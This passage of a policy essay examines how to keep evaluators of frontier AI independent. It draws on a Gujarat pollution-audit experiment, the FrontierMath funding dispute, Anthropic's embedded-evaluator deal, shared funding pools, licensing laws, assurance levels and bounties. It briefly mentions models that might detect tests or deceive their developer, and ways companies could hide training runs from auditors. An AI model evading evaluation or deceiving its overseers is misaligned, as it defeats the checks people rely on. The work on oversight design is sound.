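| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
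| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20% without warning |
| What accuracy earned | Nothing extra | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. The researchers had the pollution measured again and found that 29% of audits had falsely shown a plant meeting the standard. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

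Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants. The researchers measured this in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, so the result doesn't depend on the auditors' reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the reform did not simply replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

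Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would gain business by being known as lenient. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples, an auditor couldn't do the work properly, no matter who had assigned it. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

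### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment and fixed fees would be the easiest parts to copy. A fund could pay a fixed fee for testing a model under an agreed plan, whatever the evaluator found. The fee would have to cover the work, because an underpaid evaluator can save money by giving the model fewer attempts or less computing power, which would make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

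Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. The Gujarat study drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer from the inside, and they have different specialities, so a draw might have only two suitable candidates. Even a draw between two would stop the developer from picking the more lenient one. But while access is voluntary, the developer could refuse to admit the evaluator selected.

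Re-checks would be harder still. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same equipment, so a large difference suggested that the auditor had misreported. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores because one built a better agent scaffold. If pay depended on agreeing with the re-checker, an evaluator could lose money for finding a dangerous ability that the re-checker missed, so a fund should probably not copy Gujarat's accuracy pay. Re-checkers could still confirm that an evaluator ran the reported tests on the right version of the model and that a random sample of the records supported its scores.

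An AI fund would also need to re-check a much larger share of the work. An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, a team that falsified all 15 audits would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of at least one re-check. An AI evaluator that carried out two assessments a year would have only a 36% chance. To raise that to 96%, the fund would have to re-check about 80% of assessments.

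Even truthful reports might change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of Gujarat's plants. Gujarat's regulator often punished polluters and could have a plant's electricity cut off. Britain's AI Security Institute can't block a release, so a developer that gets a bad report mainly has to worry about how its customers, investors and the press will react.

### FrontierMath

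Epoch AI's work for OpenAI shows how a funder can cast doubt on a test without asking anyone to falsify a result. Epoch announced FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, and the contract barred Epoch from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but got it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. When OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25%, it already had most of the problems and solutions.

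Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying, so any who objected to helping it had no chance to decline. One of Epoch's contractors complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that most contractors had the impression that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

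Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the public didn't know about OpenAI's role, but not why contributors didn't know that an AI company was involved.

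Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to it, and a company with access to the problems can benefit without training on them. For example, it could test many versions of a model on the problems and develop the one that did best.

Besiroglu also said Epoch could verify results independently using a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. But according to Epoch's clarification, it was still finalising this set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. A set of 50 can reveal only a large unfair advantage. If a model's true score were 25% on both the 50 problems and the other 250, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points.

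OpenAI's money probably didn't change Epoch's own measurements, since Epoch later published a much lower score for the released version of o3. The arrangement did more damage to the benchmark's fairness, because OpenAI could study the test and its rivals could not. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

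Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part. It later acknowledged that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. It said it would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, by publishing the benchmarks or selling access to any company.

These promises left the original deal in place. Epoch AI reports that it corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, leaving 338 in the full set, and that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them. A newer collection avoids much of this difficulty because its problems had no known solutions that a sponsor could buy. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that it consists of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer can check.

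### Anthropic and Accenture

OpenAI paid for a benchmark that others could also take. Anthropic is paying for an assessment of itself by its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's 18 September announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, more than twice the British institute's annual budget.

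Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the funding announcement says that money from a common pool or from government would be better, but that neither is available yet. Governments do pay for their own safety institutes, but Anthropic lacks an outside source of money for private evaluators who work inside developers.

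A pooled fund would remove only part of this conflict, because Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). If Faculty wrote a damaging report, Anthropic could favour another consulting firm. Even if Anthropic took the criticism well, Accenture could lose money, because clients who read that Claude was unsafe might cancel their projects with Accenture.

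Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. American law now restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling its products.

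Accenture's size counts in its favour because it could survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small evaluator with one main client might have to close. It also knows how companies use AI, which many safety researchers do not. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also means that Accenture makes money from the products of Anthropic's main rival.

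Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that the arrangement is not ideal. But it could reduce its power over the evaluator without waiting for a government or its competitors, for example by putting several years' funding into a trust it doesn't control. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove content from Meta's products. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for six years, and that nobody can end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. The board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, so it can't ignore the company altogether, but Meta can't cut off its funding immediately after a decision it dislikes.

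### Conflicts that don't involve a fee

An evaluator can have a financial interest in a developer even if the developer doesn't pay for the evaluation. Many people with the right skills used to work for AI companies and may still own shares in them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell these shares for some time. If an assessor holds shares worth $1 million and a harsh report would lower the company's value by 3%, publishing it would cost the assessor $30,000.

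Donors can have such interests too. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists more than $13 million from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2024, and $600,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an online commentary, says that Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. It also says that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times. A fair rater would produce the same pattern if Anthropic had the best practices in a disappointing group, so the ranking alone is not evidence of bias, but readers still need to know about the connection.

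Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before co-founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. People who have worked at a developer know what records a company keeps and which questions to ask, and once they have left, they are less of a worry than assessors who hope to be hired by one.

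Free credits from several developers are safer than credits from one, but less so than it might seem. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that five developers have offered the institute credits. If OpenAI withdrew its offer, Anthropic's credits would not pay for tests of OpenAI's models.

Friendships and shared beliefs are the hardest conflicts to deal with. Earlier research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results are encouraging because auditors with established ties to the industry became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors probably knew when a reading was false. An AI evaluator who shares a developer's assumptions may make an honest mistake, and a better-designed fee won't correct that.

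Sarma and colleagues argue that people who forecast AI progress share social networks and incentives with AI companies, which can lead both groups to make the same errors. This probably applies to evaluators too, who may all miss the same dangers, as bounty hunters might if they learned the same techniques. A fund could reduce this risk by hiring some assessors from outside the field, such as accident investigators or bank auditors, to work alongside the specialists.

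### What evaluators promise

Evaluators try to protect their independence in quite different ways:

| Organisation | What it promises or discloses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| METR | It took no payment from OpenAI for its 2026 investigation of the company's agents, and disclosed its use of free credits | It depended on OpenAI's invitation and computing |
| Transluce | It accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot | OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
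| Apollo Research | Under its terms, OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI decides whether to invite it back |
| AVERI | It names its main institutional donors, and no donor provides most of its money | Its donors include current and former staff of frontier developers |

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict by refusing a fee. Apollo's rule protects its report but not its future work. AVERI differs slightly because it sees itself mainly as a think tank that will run some pilot audits. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and AVERI wants insurers to consider audits when setting prices. That donor could profit if AVERI's ideas were adopted, although its interest is in audits taking place, not in a good result for any one developer.

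Transluce has agreed to report the conditions of its pilot under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. AVERI is a founding member of the forum, and some AVERI staff helped write the standard. Brundage calls AEF-1 "an early 'bronze standard'" and wants a more detailed one. If every evaluator reported its conditions in the same format, readers could at least compare them.

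FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, limits its income from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. A numerical limit is easier to check than a general promise, and this one means FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income if all those developers stopped paying at once. AVERI's rule is looser because it would allow one donor to give 45% of AVERI's money, and that donor could force deep cuts by leaving. FAR.AI also says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish and won't withhold a finding to spare a company competitive harm.

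A drawback of refusing developers' money is that donors end up paying to check some of the richest companies in the world. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support too unpredictable and small to sustain the number of assessments that governments and the public want. An evaluator without wealthy donors can't afford to refuse developers' money.

### Who would control a common fund?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. For companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund.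 Assessors would have to move to a different developer after a set period.

A developer that disliked a report could still leave a voluntary fund. If five companies contributed equally, its departure would cut the budget by a fifth. All the assessors would share the loss, so the developer could not single out the one that had criticised it. The threat of leaving would be weaker than the threat of ending a direct contract, though the fund's managers would still have a reason to avoid upsetting a major contributor.

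Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes contributions to an evaluation fund compulsory. They point out that public companies already have to fund the board that oversees American auditors, and that drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Under their plan, a separate administrator would collect the money, and a committee with fixed terms would assign the work. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

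Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a plan. The committee would check their competence and security before comparing prices. It would pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of the result. Unlike a failure-finding bounty, the scheme would deliberately not pay more for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeating earlier work, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. These repeats would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks.

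The weakness of any such fund is that it moves the developers' power over evaluators to the committee. The committee might repeatedly pass over plans from an evaluator that had embarrassed it or the politicians who appointed it. The evaluator would struggle to prove that this was punishment, because judging a plan always involves some discretion. The committee might also be hard to staff, because people who know enough to compare two plans for testing a frontier model have often worked with the evaluators who wrote them or with the developer.

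Drawing lots among all qualified evaluators would leave the committee much less discretion. Kalkar and colleagues would allow either competition or an open rotation when several evaluators qualify. The Gujarat experiment supports using a draw for routine assessments, although it tested random assignment only in combination with other changes. Competition makes more sense for unusual work, such as studying a model's internal workings, where the best team may be far better than the second best.

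Mixing the sources of money would also help. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, two groups that seldom want the same result. One committee oversees its research and another reviews it. A fund for AI evaluation could likewise combine public money with fees from developers, so that neither side could close it down alone.

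Even a well-run fund could not make a developer give its evaluators access. British financial regulation has a simpler arrangement that covers both access and payment. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to pay for a review by an independent expert, whom either the authority or the bank appoints. If the authority always appointed the expert, the bank could not choose its own reviewer, and no fund would be needed. Doing the same for AI developers would require a regulator with the legal power to order such a review.

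## Should the state test AI itself or license others to do it?

A regulator with the legal power to order a review must decide who carries it out. It could test models with its own staff, or it could license private evaluators, which American lawmakers call independent verification organisations (IVOs). It could also split the work between the two, as governments often do when checking aircraft, medical devices and company accounts.

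### How other industries divide the work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine inspection systems, eight American and one European. For each, they asked who develops the test, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Public bodies tended to do more in industries that scored high on what the study calls "criticality". This combines how much outsiders could be harmed, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. In aviation, the state is heavily involved in all three jobs. For radio equipment, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the state checks only the firms. The number of companies matters too, because a public body can inspect a few large companies itself but not thousands of small ones.

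Stein and colleagues turn this into three steps:

1. **Criticality.** If it is high, the auditor should be a public body or a specialist whom the state appoints.
2. **Efficiency.** Find out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them quickly. A large number of routine checks favours private firms.
3. **Suitable auditor.** Match each job to the kind of auditor that the first two steps favour.

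For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks when the tests need privileged access to a model. Under public oversight, private firms could check a company's management, security and scores on standard benchmarks.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes what governments do and doesn't show what works. A system that looks public can also leave much of the work to companies. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The framework treats public bodies as potentially the most independent auditors, which is true of their relations with developers, but ministers in both Britain and the United States have changed their institute's remit to suit their own priorities.

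Stein and colleagues roughly estimated how many people a public body would need by scaling the staff of other regulators to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. Using medical device regulators as the benchmark gave 100 to 200 people, and using nuclear cybersecurity regulators gave 1,250 to 2,000. They settled on "100s", but acknowledged that the number of audits an industry needs may not be proportional to its size. Britain's AISI, with just over 100 technical staff, is near the bottom of that range.

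### One risk, several testers

Suppose a developer says its new model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. An epidemic would harm people who never used the model, and nobody knows exactly how much difference a model's help would make. Testing the claim requires virologists, who are scarce, and a version of the model without safeguards. A detailed report of a failure could help an attacker. All four parts of criticality are high, so the first step suggests that a public body or its appointees should test the claim.

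The second step leads to the same conclusion. Only a handful of companies train such models, so even a slow public body could keep up, and it can use secret information that a private firm would struggle to get. The state should therefore judge the evidence itself, though it might appoint specialists with security clearance to help collect it.

Other claims about the same virus suit different testers. A licensed firm could check whether the finished model refuses a standard list of dangerous questions. It could also check whether the company followed its own release procedure, which is much like an ordinary audit. Security companies already test whether thieves could steal valuable data, so they could run the same test on the version of the model without safeguards. The state might still want to see their worst findings first.

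The division of work between the state and private testers can change as people learn more. In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. This is a good argument for public testers taking on new risks first and the state licensing others once the tests are routine.

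But giving one public body both jobs may be unwise. Stein and colleagues want safety institutes to run critical tests and also review other people's audits. Kalkar and colleagues say the body that designates IVOs should not conduct evaluations, because that would create conflicts of interest. An institute that had missed a danger might be reluctant to punish a licensed firm for missing it too. A government could avoid this by having one body test models and another license evaluators.

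The United States tried a mix of the two in early 2025, when its safety institute chose Scale AI as a private evaluator. According to Scale AI, the agreement let the government create benchmarks while independent organisations ran the tests, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute. That June, Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale. Because an evaluator can lose its independence within months of being approved, its licence would need to lapse, or at least come up for review, when its ownership changes.

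### What should a licence guarantee?

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, the standard that Transluce agreed to follow in its OpenAI pilot, is the nearest thing to a set of licence conditions. The Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*, which also says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible evaluator needs:

- enough access to the system, at minimum the freedom to put any question to it and ideally a view of its internal workings;
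- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
- enough time to be thorough;
- control over the scope, the methods and how the results appear.

The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, payment must not depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. People who own shares in the developer, or whose close relatives do, should not work on the evaluation.

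The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) says that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. Accenture, which owns Anthropic's embedded evaluator Faculty, seems to fall far short of this condition because it does other business with Anthropic. The letter appeared on the same day Anthropic announced the partnership.

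The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members meet a reasonable standard themselves. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many of the twelve members share funders and staff with the AI industry. Bak-Coleman's sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), looks for loopholes in AEF-1 itself.

One gap in the checklist is clearly real. It asks whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left such a job or hope to start one soon. During METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure page for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. A less scrupulous evaluator could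 have kept quiet. The scientific journal *PNAS* closes this gap by asking authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a rival developer's stake in them but doesn't expressly forbid the rival from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small stake may give it no influence. But OpenAI would have reason to distrust a harsh report from a firm partly owned by its main competitor, just as the public would distrust a mild report from a firm that OpenAI owned.

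A government that adopted AEF-1 could fix both problems by adding a few sentences. It would be harder to stop evaluators from worrying about whether the developer will invite them back, because someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator, and a disclosure form can't arrange that.

### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 sets conditions for an evaluator's work but gives readers no measure of how much confidence to place in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for that purpose. Each successive level gives auditors more access and leaves them less to take on trust. The cost estimates are rough.

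| Level | Time and cost | What auditors examine | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, some private documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
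| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems partly from the inside, samples of training and test records, decisions, staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internal workings, any process or decision, continuous records of computing use | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
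| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the hardware, and sites that several teams inspect without warning | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A company might test one model properly but secretly train a second, more dangerous one. At AAL-1, auditors would examine the first model and probably find nothing wrong. At AAL-2, they would also check that the model they tested was the one customers receive. This would have exposed the switch on the Llama 4 leaderboard, but auditors could still miss the secret model. At AAL-3, they would compare the company's computing use with its declared training runs and would probably notice a large amount unaccounted for.

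Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 is at best very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. Apollo's OpenAI pilot seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It lasts months and includes training records, as AAL-2 requires, but OpenAI limits the interviews and, according to Apollo, the scope.

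The scale is useful because "independently audited" could mean anything from three weeks of API access to years of work inside the company. If a law requires an audit without specifying a level, companies have a reason to buy the cheapest audit.

### What the law requires so far

American lawmakers have taken up licensing faster than testing by the state. Kalkar and colleagues list these measures as of October 2026:

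| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo a check? | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | No | A state agency designates IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, September 2026 | No | AI auditors must join a state register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, May 2026 | No | A pilot with up to five approved IVOs |
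| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Independent audits concerning catastrophic risk |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted, April 2026 | No | A study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Proposed, December 2025 | No | A voluntary licence for IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier models, twice a year | The federal institute CAISI would license the IVOs |
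| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year | The Commerce Department would license the IVOs |

Of the enacted laws, only the one in Illinois requires developers to undergo outside audits, and not until 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent but, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the law names no body to decide which auditors qualify. California has a procedure for approving evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. The federal proposals would combine mandatory audits with a procedure for approving auditors.

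Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer for verification by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence if they are sued. This incentive may work, but it also makes lenient evaluators more valuable to companies. The Great American AI Act would add to this problem by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An evaluator that was merely careless would then face little risk of being sued by the people its mistake had harmed.

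Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government would also have to convince a court of the danger before it could block a model. This draft and the Great American AI Act would both override some state laws, so Congress could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one happens. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part of its bill because the wording was not precise enough.

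In the European Union, by contrast, developers who sign the code of practice promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. According to Fortune (2026), the code also requires developers to give external evaluators free access.

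Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still has to show in some other way that it meets its mandatory duties under the AI Act. The code doesn't create a licence, and the developer chooses the evaluator. Who counts as a qualified evaluator also matters because of the second exception. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on this question and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

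The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Stein and colleagues favour this arrangement for critical risks when a public body lacks the skills. Fewer companies are likely to face outside evaluation than news reports might suggest. The Act lets companies carry out most assessments of AI that decides on loans or social benefits themselves, although Fortune describes the assessment as "external".

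### The case against licensing

A licence doesn't stop companies from capturing the evaluators they pay. Gujarat's pollution auditors were all state-certified, yet many of their audits wrongly passed plants. Paying evaluators from a common fund would help, and Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one institution that would both accredit and fund evaluators. That would be simpler than creating two, but an evaluator that had a dispute with the clearinghouse could lose both its licence and its income.

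There may also be too few people to license. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries, as well as California, want mandatory AI audits. Stein and colleagues estimate that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Suppose a law required six developers to be audited for four threats each every six months. With a dozen auditors per threat, running all the audits at once would take 288 auditors. If each audit took three months, each team could cover two developers and 144 auditors would be enough, as long as it was acceptable for the same team to see two rivals' secrets.

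Money is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of experienced evaluators, which more funding can't fix by next spring. At $1 million each, twelve AAL-2 audits a year would cost $12 million, far less than Anthropic alone expects to spend each year on its work with Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues note that the present pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, so licensing everyone who qualifies today could mean licensing people with the same blind spots. The researchers want training, formal certificates and tests in which evaluators don't know that the case is a trial. A mandatory law could start with the few largest developers and expand as more people qualify.

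The science of AI testing is a harder problem. Licensing lift inspectors makes sense because people know what makes a lift safe. AISI thinks AI testing is too young to certify that a system is safe, and a licence might lock in today's methods just as models become able to detect them. Ohio's bill partly addresses this by letting the state revoke a licence if the evaluator's methods become obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators only for particular kinds of work and require them to say when no reliable method exists.

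This is sensible, but evaluators could get a licence for measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests long before they could get one for judging whether it would deceive its developer. The public might assume that the early licences covered the harder claims too.

Licensed private inspectors have given false assurance of this kind before. TÜV Rheinland, one of the German TÜV inspection companies that Koivula and Tlaie recommend as a model for AI, certified the quality controls of the French breast implant maker PIP for over a decade. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hiding this from the inspectors, who checked its procedures and paperwork but didn't cut open its implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. An AAL-2 audit has a similar weakness, because its auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

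An honest company can also pass an audit that means very little. California's SB 53 can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so auditors may well check companies against rules the companies wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development. An auditor could never find that a company had broken such a promise, because even brief consideration would keep it.

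All the scorers worked at SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger risk management, and they judged what companies had written rather than what the companies did. But the gap between companies is informative whatever one thinks of the criteria. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54%, so companies could clearly make much stronger promises. A licensing law should set at least some of the requirements itself, and Stelling and colleagues' list of existing best practices would be a reasonable place to start.

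The public also needs to see what an audit covered. Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing a short statement about each evaluation and giving the oversight body the full report. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes about access, so OpenAI would no longer make the final decision in a dispute like the one it had with Apollo.

These objections also apply to state testing. AISI competes for the same scarce experts and uses the same young science. Its advantage is that it doesn't need to please a customer, and licensed evaluators would need protection from that pressure before they could replace it.

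### Where bounties would fit

A regulator that licenses evaluators could use an evaluation-building bounty to buy new tests and give the same secret set to every licensed firm. Developers would then gain less by shopping around for a lenient firm, because it could not choose easier questions. But if one firm leaked the tests, they would no longer be reliable for any of the firms.

A failure-finding bounty could check the evaluators' work. Suppose a licensed firm reports that a customer service agent never reveals other people's records, and the regulator offers $20,000 to anyone who can make the agent reveal one. A successful claim would count against the firm when its licence came up for renewal, unless the developer had changed the agent since the audit. The regulator would have to pay for the bounty itself or charge all firms equally, because a firm that had to pay for its own mistakes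 would have a reason to dispute every claim.

Employees can report what happens inside a company, which members of the public can't test. Brundage and colleagues include bounties at AAL-4 for whistleblowers who reveal stolen models or computing use the company has not accounted for. The US financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to large penalties.

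Suppose 50 employees know about a secret training run. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If a reward raised each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 78%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real gain could be smaller, and a large reward might attract false accusations that auditors would have to investigate. A reward would also do little to persuade employees who expected claiming it to end their careers, so the law would also have to protect them from dismissal.
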